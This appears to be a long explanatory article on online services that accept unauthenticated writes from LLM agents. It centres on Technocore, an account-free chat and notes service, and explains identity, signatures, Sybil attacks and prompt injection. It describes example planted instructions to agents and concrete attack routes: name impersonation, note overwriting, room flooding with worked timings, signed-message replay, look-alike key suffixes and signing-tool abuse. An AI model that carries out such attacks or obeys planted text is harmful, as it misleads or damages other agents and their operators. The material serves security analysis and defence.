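# Unauthenticated write access for LLM agents: services where anyone can write anything

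## What it means for a service to accept writes from anyone

Unauthenticated write access is the ability to add or change content stored on an online service without proving any identity. Public wikis have offered it for decades, letting any visitor edit a page that later visitors read. Some message boards, chat rooms and shared note stores for LLM agents now offer it too. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as fetching pages, posting messages or running tools. Agents both read from and write to these services, often with no person looking at the text in between. The service's operator has to decide which writes to accept, and anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how far it may act on what it reads there.

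### What a service can check

A login page serves several purposes at once, which are easy to mistake for one until the page is removed.

The US standards institute NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Online, the check is usually narrower. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms describes it as the caller proving control of something that belongs to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Linking the account to a real person takes a further procedure, identity proofing, which most forums never attempt. An encrypted web connection, marked by the padlock in a browser, normally authenticates the server to the visitor and leaves the visitor anonymous.

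Without authentication, readers get a self-asserted name, which the writer typed and nobody has checked. Web requests have a standard field for one, called "From". *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard that defines web requests, recommends that automated programs use this field to send the email address of the person responsible, so that a site's staff can contact that person with complaints. Anyone can enter anyone else's address, and the standard advises servers not to use the field for authentication or access control.

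Authorization is the decision about what a caller may do. NIST's *authorization* entry lists about a dozen definitions, most of them variations on granting or denying access. A service with no login still has an authorization rule, which is that everybody may do whatever the software allows. Authentication and authorization can also exist separately. A capability URL, an unguessable web address that gives access to whoever knows it, authorizes people without identifying them. A site may also authenticate every user and then let each of them edit all the others' posts.

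Message integrity means that the reader sees the same text the writer wrote. IEEE's *Authentication* page describes "message authentication" as covering both who sent a message and whether it was altered in transit, which may be one reason people confuse integrity with logging in. Encryption in transit stops outsiders from altering a message on its way to the server, but it doesn't stop the service's operator from changing it, or later anonymous callers if the service lets them edit.

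The remaining control is admission, which determines who can add anything at all. An operator can admit only invited people, charge a fee, cap the number of posts per hour, or require proof of work, a computation that a caller must complete before being admitted. Several of these measures make entry slower or more expensive but still admit strangers without identifying them.

### Design, mistake and the edit button

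Some operators leave their services open on purpose, such as Technocore, a chat and notes service with no accounts. Others do it by accident. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had accounts, but anyone could change the database behind them. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, but the accidental case is arguably worse for readers. Usernames and profiles suggest that somebody checked who was posting, whereas visitors to an openly anonymous board have a chance to discount what they read.

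It also matters whether callers can overwrite existing text or only append to it. On an append-only board, a false statement appears alongside the true one, so a reader can compare them. Where callers can overwrite, the true statement may be gone, and the remaining text gives no sign of the change. A revision history helps only readers who open it, and an agent that fetches the current page does not get the history with it.

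### GET, POST and the agent that can only fetch pages

Each web request begins with a method, a word for the action the client wants. GET retrieves whatever is at an address. POST sends the server content to process, such as the fields of a form or a message for a bulletin board, and often adds something new. PUT replaces what is at the address with new content, and DELETE removes what is there. The method therefore partly shows whether a request appends or overwrites, though a server's programmer can make POST do either.

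Fielding and colleagues class GET as a "safe" method, meaning that it is "essentially read-only" and the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Search engines rely on this when their crawlers issue GET requests to every link they find. According to the HTTP standard, one purpose of the category is to let client software restrict the other methods when it handles untrusted content. An operator who gives an agent only a page-fetching tool is applying that idea. Such a fetch-only agent can use the network only to retrieve web addresses, so it looks as though it can read and do no harm.

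But nothing in the protocol enforces the convention. Fielding and colleagues mention web editing software that puts actions into addresses, such as "page?do=delete". They require the site's owner to disable such an action when it arrives by GET, because otherwise a crawler building an index will delete pages. A GET request can also add text. An address such as example.org/say?name=Ann&text=hello carries a name and a message in its last part, and the server's programmer can choose to store both. Some services do store text sent this way. An agent that can only fetch pages may therefore still be able to write. Whether a fetch leaves something behind depends on each server the agent contacts, and the agent's operator controls none of them.

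Most servers, even well-behaved ones, log every request, whatever its method, according to the HTTP standard. If an agent puts a password in a URL, the password may end up in a log file on someone else's machine.

### How a digital signature works

A writer without an account can be recognised by signing messages. Signing software generates two related numbers, a private key that the writer keeps and a public key that anyone may have. The software computes a signature from the message and the private key and attaches it to the message. A reader's software then checks the signature against the message and the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed or if a different private key produced the signature. With a client-side signature, the signing happens on the writer's own machine, so the service never holds the private key and its operator cannot forge messages,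 though the operator can still delete them.

According to NIST, signing a message provides authenticity, integrity and support for non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot easily deny the message later. It does not provide confidentiality or protection against replay, in which someone resubmits a validly signed message and the service accepts it a second time. For example, if a maintainer signs "go ahead with the update" in March, anyone who copied the message can post it again in June, and the signature will still be valid. The usual remedy is to include a nonce in the signed message. This is a number that the signer never uses twice, so a checker who remembers old nonces can spot the copy.

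A valid signature ties a message to a key, but the reader has to learn from another source whose key it is, even if the message includes a nonce. An impostor can generate a new key pair, put the maintainer's name on the message and sign it correctly. A key does provide continuity, because two messages that verify under the same public key were signed by the same party unless someone else obtained the private key.

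### The Sybil attack

Keys take almost no effort to make, so one party can have thousands. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to look like many parties. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer systems, which store data or split up work across many strangers' computers. These systems protect themselves through redundancy, such as storing a file on five machines so that four copies remain if one is lost. This protection fails if all five are really one machine using five names.

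Douceur separates an entity (the actual machine or party) from an identity (what it presents to others). A hash of a public key, a short fingerprint computed from the key, makes a good identity in that nobody can forge it and it persists over time. But nobody can tell from two such hashes whether they belong to different entities. He argues that two strangers can directly show they are distinct only by performing a task that one of them could not have done alone. He suggests a puzzle in which the checker sends a random number y, and the newcomer must find values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z strung together ends in n zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single computation.

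His proofs show that this achieves little. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities even if the checker tests everyone at the same moment. If the checker tests newcomers one after another, as a public service open to them at any hour does, there is no limit, because the attacker can finish one puzzle and start the next on the same hardware. For example, suppose a puzzle takes an ordinary laptop ten seconds. A machine a hundred times faster could solve ten a second, enough to create 864,000 new identities a day.

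Letting members vouch for newcomers fails too. If q vouchers are enough for entry, q colluding members can admit any number of fake ones. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. He adds that some systems rely on such an authority implicitly, for instance by treating each internet address as one participant. Changes in how people obtain addresses can then remove the protection without anyone noticing. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which categorized 90 papers on the problem, likewise found no general solution, and reported that resource tests were nonetheless the most common proposal.

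Requiring money or effort to write can still be worthwhile, because it makes attacks harder and many spammers will move to services that require less. But it doesn't let a reader tell how many different people are writing.

### Why text can hijack the reader

Open writing is a different problem for LLM agents than it was for people because of prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. An agent that finds "delete your files" on a message board might do it, while a person probably would not.

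The general weakness is old. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it to telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could operate the switch by whistling. The phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

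*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page as one sequence of text, and it predicts what comes next. Nothing marks some words as commands and the rest as data. In his example, a recruiter uses an LLM tool to score CVs, and a candidate can attack it without having access to it by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

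Developers label which parts of the text came from the user and which came from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style outweighs the label, so a command in a web page works because it sounds like something a user would write. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly rates such labels as good engineering practice, not as a hard security boundary. Labels and training can lower the success rate of these attacks, but experiments are needed to determine by how much. David C advises assuming that some risk remains and limiting what a deceived agent can do.

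Text can also mislead an agent without containing a command. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this judgment manipulation. In their example, an agent reviewing a paper scores it too highly because the paper describes itself as the best work in its field. They require that adding irrelevant material leave the agent's decision unchanged, or J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d the material the agent has to read, δ any addition that does not bear on the right answer, and J the resulting decision. A filter that looks for planted commands would miss the boastful paper because it contains none.

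An attacker usually has to get the text in front of the agent, such as by email or on a web page the agent happens to visit. A service with unauthenticated write access removes that step. Agents may also use the service to leave each other legitimate requests, so a rule to ignore anything phrased as an instruction would not work for its users.

### The harms

Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, name spoofing, privacy leakage and denial of service among the risks when agents from different organisations work together. On a service that anyone can write to, the list is somewhat longer, and an attacker need not break into anything:

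- Impersonation: a stranger posts "release approved" under the project maintainer's name.
- Spam and flooding: a script adds ten thousand notes overnight and the useful ones drop out of sight.
- Overwriting: someone edits a shared setup guide so that the download link leads to their own server.
- Planted instructions: a comment on a bug report tells any agent reading it to email its configuration file to an outside address.
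- False agreement among invented writers: one person opens nine accounts, and all nine confirm that a software package is safe.
- Leaked secrets: an agent asks for help and pastes in an error log with an access key in it, on a page that anyone can read.

No single check covers all of these. A signature helps against impersonation if the reader already knows the right key, but it doesn't help against the nine accounts, because each can sign with its own key. The last item needs no attacker until somebody reads the page.

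### Four questions for any such service

Four narrower questions are more useful here than "Is it secure?", which is too vague. They apply to a chat room, a wiki or an agent's memory store.

1. Who may write? The answer has to cover every route in, including GET requests and direct access to the database, and not just the form on the front page.
2. Who may overwrite? This includes deleting, and it includes the service's own operator.
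3. What is checked? A service might check a password, a signature, a completed puzzle or nothing, and each of the first three is evidence of something different.
4. What is the reader shown? A service may verify signatures and then display only the typed name, or send an agent plain text with the result of the check stripped out, in which case the reader is no better off than if nobody had checked.

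## Technocore: a chat and notes service with no accounts

Technocore is a public chat and note-keeping service for LLM agents, run by the company FLOP Labs at technocore.chat. It has no accounts or passwords, so anyone who can open a web address can post in most of its chat rooms and replace most of its notes. FLOP Labs is also developing Flop, a proposed blockchain on which agents would pay for computing power, as the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained reported in September 2026. In the README (the introductory document) for the chat software, *technocore-chat*, the company describes the service as separate from any such protocol, with no payments to settle and no keys to hold. The source code is public, and anyone can run a copy.

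### Rooms, notes and addresses that write

A room is a running list of messages. An agent reads the room called "lobby" by fetching the address /r/lobby, and the server returns the latest 50 messages, oldest first. To post there as "alice", it fetches /r/lobby/say/alice/hello%20bob, where %20 stands for a space. The server stores "hello bob" with the time and the next number in the room's sequence. Posting to an unused room name creates the room. An agent that remembers the last number it saw can ask for only newer messages, and can have the server wait up to ten seconds for one to arrive.

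A note is one piece of text stored under a namespace and a key. Fetching /kv/plans/next returns the note "next" in the namespace "plans", and fetching /kv/plans/next/set/ship%20it replaces its text with "ship it". According to the service's manual, *agent-chat*, a message can have up to 4,096 characters and a note up to 8,192. The server deletes any room or note that nobody has written to for seven days, and any room that still has only its first message after 24 hours.

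Many agents use fetching tools that keep a copy of each page and reuse it when the agent requests the same address again, so an agent checking a room for new messages could keep seeing an old copy. The manual's remedy is to fetch a slightly different address each time.

Opening a link can post a message, so a crawler that follows a "say" address on an ordinary web page may write to Technocore by accident. An attacker could also plant an instruction for a fetch-only agent to open a "say" address with a password filled in, and would then only have to read the password in the room. FLOP Labs never turns anything an agent wrote into a clickable link on its page for human visitors.

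### The case for having no accounts

Technocore has no accounts because FLOP Labs wants agents that can only fetch pages to be able to take part fully. An ordinary account requires an agent to send a form by POST and then present a cookie or key with each request, and a simple page-fetching tool can do neither. Such an agent also can't run signing software or compute a proof of work. Agents that can sign their posts may do so, but FLOP Labs promises to allow unsigned posts forever.

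Having no accounts also means that the server has no password database to steal and that people who maintain an agent need not store a secret for it. *technocore*, by the self-described agent nonce-sense (2026), documents a client program for the service. The program uses a scheduled job on GitHub, a code-hosting site, to rewrite its own note every 12 hours, which protects the note from the seven-day deletion. The job needs no password because anyone may rewrite the note, so anyone can also replace its contents.

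Fetch-only agents could still have accounts, because an account doesn't have to involve a form or a cookie. An operator could give each agent a secret address to post through, such as /w/x9k2f7.../say/hello, and reserve the name "alice" for messages sent through one particular address. A fetch-only agent could use this as easily as it uses Technocore now. One party could still collect a thousand such addresses, but a stranger could no longer post as alice. The secret would end up in server logs and in the agent's transcript, and somebody would have to replace it when it leaked. FLOP Labs already accepts those drawbacks for private rooms, so it probably left out accounts as much for simplicity as because of the limits of fetch-only agents.

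Fetch-only agents are not quite the "full peer" that FLOP Labs describes. A message sent by GET has to fit in a URL of about 16 KB, and the encoding turns one Chinese character into nine bytes, so an agent writing in Chinese gets about 1,800 characters per message, less than half the nominal limit. Fetch-only agents also can't post in the few kinds of room that accept only signed messages.

### Anyone can be alice

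Callers can put any name in a "say" address. Suppose a project's agent posts "tests still failing, do not release" as alice in the morning, and in the afternoon a stranger fetches /r/lobby/say/alice/release%20approved. The server accepts both, and readers see two messages from alice. The agent cannot reserve the name, and the two records differ only in their text, number and time.

The server does warn readers by putting a tilde before every unproved name in the plain-text view, so both messages appear under ~alice. The manual explains the mark as "self-asserted, proved nothing". A writer who has signed appears under a shortened public key instead. The tilde helps only agents that have read the manual or been told by their operators what it means. Others could easily take ~alice for a chat nickname. Programs that request the room as JSON, a structured data format, have to check whether the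 "from" field holds a key or a name.

Names can contain only lower-case Latin letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so nobody can imitate alice with a look-alike Cyrillic letter. Nobody can choose a name that passes for a full public key either, since Technocore's keys contain colons and capitals. But an impostor hardly needs these tricks, because anyone can use the name alice itself.

### Notes belong to the last writer

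Callers can only append to a room, but each write to a note replaces its previous text. If a team stores its setup instructions in a note, a stranger can overwrite them with one request, and the manual lists no request to restore the earlier text. The client program on the *technocore MCP server* page of Glama, a directory of tools for agents, reads temperature forecasts for 48 cities from such notes. Its documentation warns users that anyone can overwrite them.

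Agents can also overwrite notes by accident. Two agents might both read a note that reads "3 tasks done", each finish a task, and each write "4 tasks done". The count should be five, but neither agent notices the error. To prevent this, the server offers conditional writes, in which an agent includes the text it expects to find and the server makes the change only if that text is still there. The second agent's request then fails with an error that contains the current text, so the agent can correct its count and try again. An agent can also make a write conditional on the note not existing yet, which guarantees that when several agents try to claim a job, one of them gets it.

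Winning a claim doesn't stop another agent from doing the same job. Suppose agent A claims a database update and then stalls for ten minutes. Agent B treats A as crashed, replaces the claim with its own and starts the update. When A recovers, it continues as if it still held the claim and runs the update a second time. FLOP Labs states this limit in the manual and the README. The manual also advises treating a silent agent as "unknown", never as dead, but that advice doesn't specify how long B should wait.

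Conditional writes settle races between agents that are trying to cooperate, but they don't protect notes from a hostile caller. The condition is optional, so a caller who wants to destroy a note can leave it out.

### Invisible characters

Before storing a message or note, the server replaces every invisible character with a space, including line breaks, zero-width characters, and control codes that reverse the direction of text. It does this because it stores one record per line and because someone could use invisible text to smuggle instructions to an agent. The model receives these characters even though a person cannot see them.

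Removing line breaks also prevents a writer from making one message look like two by adding a line break and then text in the format of another agent's post. However, it means nobody can post a program or a list over several lines. Text in Persian and several Indian scripts also comes out slightly wrong, because their ordinary spelling uses zero-width characters.

The measure does not address visible instructions. For those, FLOP Labs relies on the manual's advice to treat messages as "Data, not instructions." An agent may well read that advice and still follow a command further down.

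### Limits by network address

FLOP Labs limits each network address to 120 reads and 30 writes a minute. It limits addresses rather than names because a spammer could pick a new name for every message. This makes the network address the kind of implicit authority on identity that Douceur warned about.

A per-address allowance only roughly limits each party. One party can rent many addresses, while agents on the same hosting service may share one and use up each other's allowance. Sharing could affect fetch-only agents most, since their fetching tools often run on the model provider's servers.

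The limit also depends on the operator configuring the server correctly. Many sites sit behind a proxy, a server that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. Every request then reaches the chat server from the proxy's address, so by default all callers share a single allowance. The operator can have the chat server read the original address from a line that the proxy adds to each request. But if callers can also reach the chat server directly, they can write that line themselves and invent a new address for every request. FLOP Labs therefore tells operators to block direct access before they turn this setting on.

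### A log that only the server writes

Agents that have never met need a way to find each other. The public directory sorts rooms by activity, so a new, quiet room is hard to spot. FLOP Labs added a log at /r/events, where the server writes a line whenever someone creates a public room. Agents can read the log but cannot post to it. A forged "created" line would steer agents into a room the forger chose, and FLOP Labs considers a log that allows this worse than no log.

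The rule protects less than this reason suggests. A forger who wants visitors can create a real room called "release-coordination", and the server will announce it. The rule guarantees that every announced room was actually created and that its creator used one of the 20 new rooms that the README allows each address per day. It also keeps long planted instructions out of the log, because a room name can have at most 48 characters.

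The directory shows a topic beside each room. The topic is an ordinary note, so a stranger can relabel a busy room that other agents already trust, for example by adding "moved to" and the name of another room.

### Unlisted rooms

An agent can create a private room by starting its name with "p-" and adding a long random string. The server leaves such rooms out of the directory and the log, since even an anonymous entry would reveal when somebody had created one. The room's address is then a capability URL, meaning that anyone who has it can use the room. FLOP Labs says such a name has about 150 bits of randomness, but its example command generates 12 random bytes, or 96 bits, which is still enough to make guessing impractical.

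The main risk is that a room's address leaks. The address appears in the agent's transcript and in the server's access log, and the operator can read everything in the room unless the agents encrypt it. Anyone who gets the address can read the room and write in it under any name. The members cannot revoke one person's access, so after a leak they can only move to a new room and share its address with everyone except the intruder.

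### Flooding a room

The server keeps about 10 MiB of messages per room and drops the oldest when a room outgrows this. A stranger can therefore erase a conversation by posting enough rubbish after it. 10 MiB is 10,485,760 bytes, so a room holds 2,560 messages of 4,096 bytes each, ignoring the overhead that the server adds to every record:

10,485,760 ÷ 4,096 = 2,560 messages

2,560 ÷ 30 writes a minute ≈ 85 minutes from one address

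2,560 ÷ 3,000 writes a minute ≈ 51 seconds from 100 addresses

These figures assume plain English text, which takes one byte per character. An emoji takes four bytes in the usual encoding. If the server stores messages in that encoding, 640 messages of 4,096 emoji each fill the room, and one address can send them in about 21 minutes.

An attacker may be able to hide earlier messages without erasing them, by posting enough new ones. An agent that fetches a room with the default options gets the latest 50 messages, and one address can post that many in under two minutes. An agent can request at most 200 messages at once, which the same address can post in under seven minutes. The earlier messages are still on the server, but an agent that checks only occasionally will not see them. An agent that tracks sequence numbers can notice a gap once the server has dropped messages, because each reply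 includes the number of the oldest message available.

Rooms lose history more easily when the whole service is full. FLOP Labs budgets 5 GiB of disk for all rooms together, but 5,120 rooms of 10 MiB each would need about ten times that. When the total exceeds the budget, the server accepts the next message in any room but cuts that room's history to 1 MiB. This holds 256 maximum-length messages in plain English, which one address can replace in under nine minutes. FLOP Labs prefers this to refusing messages, which seems reasonable for a chat service, but it means someone can shorten the history of a room they never posted in by filling up other rooms.

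### Filling the service

FLOP Labs made the opposite choice for the number of rooms and notes. These caps fail closed, so the service stops creating anything new once it reaches one, but existing rooms keep working. If the server deleted old rooms to make space, a flood of new ones would wipe out conversations that agents were still having. The drawback is that strangers who fill the quota lock out every newcomer.

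The quota depends on the date and the copy of the software. On 30 August 2026, a copy of the manual on a server identified only by its IP address listed limits of 512 rooms and 4,096 notes. The README on the same date listed 5,120 rooms and 163,840 notes, with at most 5,120 notes per namespace. The smaller figures probably belong to an older version or a separate installation, since nonce-sense had already found the 5,120-note limit per namespace in force at technocore.chat on 25 August.

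On that day the "did" namespace, where agents publish their public keys by convention, was full, and the server was refusing every new entry there. The server returned an error message in its reply, so an agent that didn't read the reply would proceed as if it had registered. By 1 September FLOP Labs had raised the limit to 131,072 notes per namespace, and nonce-sense counted about 99,430 in "did".

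According to the documentation on Glama's *technocore MCP server* page in early September, the service was also often at its limit of 10,240 rooms. The first version of that client ignored error messages, so it reported a full day of forecasts as published when the server had refused all 32 attempts and the room was still empty.

Neither author blames an attacker, and ordinary demand may have been enough to fill the service. But taking all 5,120 places on purpose would not be hard. By the README's figures, 256 addresses could do it in a day by creating 20 rooms each. After the first day, keeping the rooms would take one message per room per week, and a single address could send all 5,120 messages in under three hours.

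Notes are easier still, because the README lists no daily limit on new ones. At 30 writes a minute, one address could create 163,840 notes in just under four days. The server deletes a note only after seven idle days, so the same address could write to every note again in time to keep them all.

According to the README, the server allows 64 waiting requests at a time, with up to four from any one address, so 16 addresses can occupy every slot. Other callers then get an immediate answer instead of waiting and have to ask again, which is slower but locks nobody out.

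### Advice to people who run a copy

FLOP Labs tells anyone who hosts the software to treat it as "eventually-compromised". It should have its own machine and its own network, with no route to anything else the operator runs. This is sensible because the program accepts input from anyone on the internet, and a single bug may be enough to let an attacker in.

Some common website protections interfere with Technocore. Many sites use a service that blocks automated visitors, which on Technocore would block all the agents while the server's own health check still passed. Some firewalls search web addresses for signs of an attack, and because Technocore puts the message in the address, they may block agents' messages about a database query.

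### Spam, and a reason to have many identities

Independent developers describe a lot of spam. According to the README on Glama's *technocore-mcp* page, for another client program, automated "I am present" messages make up 70 to 77% of all traffic, and the volume makes most rooms unreadable. The figure comes from measurements that somebody posted in a Technocore room, so it is no more reliable than anything else posted there. The developer took the problem seriously enough to write a filter that removes messages that recur with only the numbers or keys changed. Because some bots rotate through a dozen different texts, the filter also removes any key that posts too often, though a spammer could avoid this by using several keys.

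FLOP Labs judges whether a room is healthy using measures such as the number of different names per message and the share of messages after which nobody posted under another name. A bot that talks to itself under one name scores badly, but if it changes its name with each message, it looks like a lively discussion. Relying on names here is a little strange, since FLOP Labs refuses to base its rate limits on them.

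Hopes of a cryptocurrency giveaway may explain some of the traffic. Unchained reports that FLOP Labs plans to give away 3.5 billion units of its cryptocurrency, of which agents could earn up to 1.2 billion based on a trial planned for late 2026. A third-party guide, *How to Set Up Your AI Agent Identity on Technocore*, tells readers that creating an identity on the chat service "positions you" for this giveaway. Another developer, 0xWarg2, points out in *technocore-mcp* that the official protocol description mentions no rewards, and warns that anyone asking people to connect a cryptocurrency wallet "for Technocore" is not from the service. Nobody seems to have shown that hopes of a giveaway cause the repetitive messages, but people who expect a reward for each identity have an obvious reason to create many and keep them all looking active.

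nonce-sense reports that someone sent a prompt injection attempt to its agent, which answers technical questions from strangers, and that the agent did not respond. As of early September 2026, there appears to be no published case of impersonation on Technocore. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful impostor's message looks just like a real one, and the server deletes messages after seven days, possibly before anyone suspects them.

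## Technocore's optional signatures and what they prove

Agents that can run software may sign their messages on Technocore, so signed and unsigned messages appear side by side in most rooms.

### One signed write

Suppose an agent wants to post a signed message telling the lobby that its project's tests are failing. It first generates a key pair for Ed25519, a common signature method and the only one Technocore accepts. To turn the 32-byte public key into a name, 0xWarg2 explains in *technocore-kit*, software adds two fixed bytes in front to mark the key type. It then writes everything in base58, an alphabet of 58 letters and digits that leaves out lookalikes such as O and 0. The result is a 56-character identifier beginning "did:key:z6Mk". DID stands for decentralized identifier, and a did:key contains the public key itself, so the server can check a signature without looking anything up.

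To post, the agent's software does the following:

1. It replaces every invisible character in the text with a space, as the server will do before storing it.
2. It picks a nonce of up to 19 digits, higher than the last one this key used in this room.
3. It joins the room, the nonce and the text with vertical bars, giving lobby|7|tests still failing, do not release.
4. It signs that string with the private key, which produces a signature of 86 characters.
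5. It sends the DID, signature, nonce and text to the server, either by POST or in a GET address that starts /r/lobby/say-signed/.

The server extracts the public key from the DID, rebuilds the string and checks the signature against it. It also checks that the nonce is high enough. If both checks pass, it stores the message with the DID as its writer and adds a sequence number and the time. The general formula is:

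signed bytes = room | nonce | text

Room names can't contain a vertical bar and nonces contain only digits, so there is only one way to split the string. If someone changes "failing" to "passing" in a signed message, or submits the signature to a different room, the server rejects the message.

The signed string doesn't identify the server. Anyone can run a copy of Technocore, and a signature for the lobby on one copy is also valid for the lobby on every other copy. If an agent signs messages on a stranger's copy, the stranger can post them at technocore.chat under the agent's key, as long as the key hasn't already used a higher nonce there. Adding the server's address to the signed string would prevent this.

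### Getting the signature right

*technocore-py*, an independent client library, lists three mistakes that make the server refuse a signed message: signing the text alone, signing it before replacing the invisible characters, and using a nonce that isn't higher than the last one. Millisecond timestamps can fail as nonces because two messages can fall in the same millisecond and clocks sometimes step backwards. *technocore-signer-mcp*, another independent tool, records each nonce in a file before it sends the message. A crash between those two steps harmlessly skips one number.

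The invisible characters cause more trouble because the service describes its rule in prose and doesn't specify it byte by byte. 0xWarg2 replaces six categories of character and trims spaces from both ends. *technocore-signer-mcp* is described as replacing only control characters. If its code matches that description, the server will refuse a signed message containing a family emoji, which uses zero-width characters to join several emoji. *technocore-py* avoids the problem by writing only unaccented Latin letters, digits and ordinary punctuation, but this rules out most of the world's languages.

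The developer of the *technocore-mcp* client on Glama thinks signing takes enough work that most agents skip it and post under a typed name, but gives no count.

FLOP Labs' own tool package for agents doesn't sign either. *technocore-signer-mcp* reports that the company worried a signing tool that took the private key as an input would encourage people to pass keys through a model's context, where they could end up in transcripts. The independent tool keeps the key in a file that a separate program reads, and the model supplies only the room and the text. This keeps the key out of the transcript, but an attacker who manipulates the model through prompt injection can still get their own text signed.

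That tool can also sign any string the agent gives it, so that the agent can prove elsewhere that it controls its key. An attacker could ask an agent to prove itself by signing "lobby|900|release approved". If the tool signs the string exactly as given, the agent's reply contains a valid signature for a lobby post the agent never meant to make. Adding a fixed prefix such as "proof:" to the string before signing it would prevent this, since no room name can contain a colon.

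### What a valid signature proves

| What a reader might conclude | Proved? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with this private key signed the message | Yes | Nobody can produce the signature without the key |
| These are the words they signed | Yes | Any change to the stored text breaks the signature |
| They signed it for a room with this name | Yes | The signed string includes the room's name |
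| The writer is the project's maintainer | No | Anyone can generate a key |
| The message is honest | No | A key holder can sign a lie |
| They wrote it at the time shown | No | The server adds the time afterwards |
| They wrote it after the message above it | No | The server assigns the sequence number |
| The room shows everything they posted | No | Each signature covers one message, and nonces may skip numbers |

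The signature doesn't cover a message's time or sequence number, because the server adds them and the writer can't know them when signing. A signed message can therefore be moved to a different context. Suppose a maintainer signs "yes, go ahead" in answer to a question about the documentation. If the server's operator moved the message below a question about deleting the database, the signature would still be valid. Writers can protect themselves by including the date and subject in the text, as in "yes, publish the new documentation, 7 October".

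Some nonces contain a date too. 0xWarg2's client uses the current time in nanoseconds as the nonce, so a reader who knows this can work out when the writer claims to have signed. The protocol doesn't require the nonce to be a time, and the writer can choose any number.

*technocore-py* includes software that lets two agents agree on a deal through signed messages, with one offering to pay the other. The only payment method so far, called "paper", is backed by nothing of value, so an offer can have a valid signature and still be worthless. According to the documentation, a signature proves who wrote an offer but not that the deal is real.

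People may also infer authorship from a signature. 0xWarg2's client can sign a statement that links a key to a particular version of a software project. But as 0xWarg2 points out, anyone can make a new key and sign such a statement about somebody else's project. The statement becomes evidence when the file containing it is inside the project, because adding it required permission to change the project.

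### Only the server checks

Readers do not appear to receive the signature. The data that a program gets with each message includes the full DID and the nonce but no signature, according to *agent-chat*, the service's manual. The README from FLOP Labs doesn't mention returning one either. The manual explains that the signature covers the cleaned text so that a record can be "re-verified later", but this requires having the signature, so perhaps only the operator can do it.

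Independent developers work on the same basis. 0xWarg2 tells readers to check a post by comparing its DID with the one they expect. In *technocore-ts*, nonce-sense (2026) treats a full DID shown beside a message as confirmation by a third party, Technocore, that the signature was valid.

This removes one of the main benefits of client-side signatures, which is that a service's operator can't forge messages. FLOP Labs, or someone who had broken into its server, could put any DID next to any text, and readers couldn't detect it.

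It also weakens the claim in *technocore-signer-mcp* that a signed message is permanently attributable to its writer. A reader who saves a copy of the room has a DID and some text, but no signature. Anyone could have typed the same thing, so the reader can't use the copy to prove who wrote a message if the writer denies it.

Being unable to verify a signature makes little difference to a fetch-only agent, which couldn't run the calculation anyway and has to rely on the server's mark. It matters to agents that could run the calculation. These agents can agree to put a second signature inside the message text, which would take 86 of the 4,096 characters and let the reader verify the rest of the text without trusting the server. Including a date in the signed text would make the second signature more useful.

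### Replaying an old message

*agent-chat* says that nobody can use a signed address twice while the original message is still in the room, which can hold 10 MiB. FLOP Labs gives a weaker guarantee in the README. The server searches only the newest 1 MiB of the room for a key's last nonce, so it accepts an old message again once 1 MiB of newer traffic has followed the key's messages. An attacker can post that much from one network address in minutes.

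For example, a maintainer signs "release approved" for version 2.3 and then posts nothing for a week. An attacker who has the original request floods the room and sends the request again on the day version 2.4 is due. The message reappears under the maintainer's real key, with a new sequence number and that day's timestamp. If the attacker has several old requests, they can replay them all in nonce order.

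Deleting a room has the same effect, because the server keeps no separate record of used nonces for ordinary rooms. Once the server deletes a single-message room under the 24-hour rule, anyone with the original request can replay it to recreate the room.

The attacker first has to obtain that request, and can't do so just by reading the room, because readers don't receive the signature. Signed GET addresses can leak through the agent's transcript or an access log. An agent that can sign can usually also send a POST, which keeps the signature out of the address and therefore out of most logs.

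If FLOP Labs showed signatures to everyone, readers could verify messages themselves but could also replay them. The company could prevent replays by permanently storing the highest nonce for each key in each room. However, strangers could fill that store by making new keys, which may be why the company accepts the weaker guarantee and describes it as deliberate.

Readers can instead store the highest nonce they have seen from each key in each room. A program that does this will detect when a message presented as new has an old nonce. An agent new to the room has no such history, so it needs a date in the message text.

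### Short keys that look alike

The plain-text view shows a signed writer as something like z6Mk…2doK, the first four and last four characters of the encoded key. FLOP Labs shortens it because 50 messages with full identifiers would use about 1,200 tokens, the units in which a model reads text. But all Ed25519 keys start with z6Mk, since those characters come from the two fixed bytes. Only the last four characters distinguish one writer from another:

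58⁴ = 11,316,496 possible endings

An attacker can generate keys until one has the same ending as the victim's. A program that makes 50,000 keys a second would find one in a little under four minutes on average. The attacker then signs messages with the new key, and the server correctly marks them as signed and shows the same short name as the victim's.

Matches will also happen by accident. If the key registry contains 99,430 different keys, there are about 4.9 billion pairs of keys, and we can expect about 437 of them to share an ending.

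The remedy is to request the room as JSON, which includes the full DID, and compare all 56 characters with a copy saved earlier. Fetch-only agents can request JSON too, but they have to compare the two strings without a program, and a model could easily pay most attention to the beginning and end, as people do.

### Rewriting a published encryption key

An agent's note in the "did" namespace serves as its profile. The note's key is the first 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash of the agent's DID. The profile can include the name of a room where the agent receives messages and a second public key (X25519) that other agents can use to encrypt messages to it.

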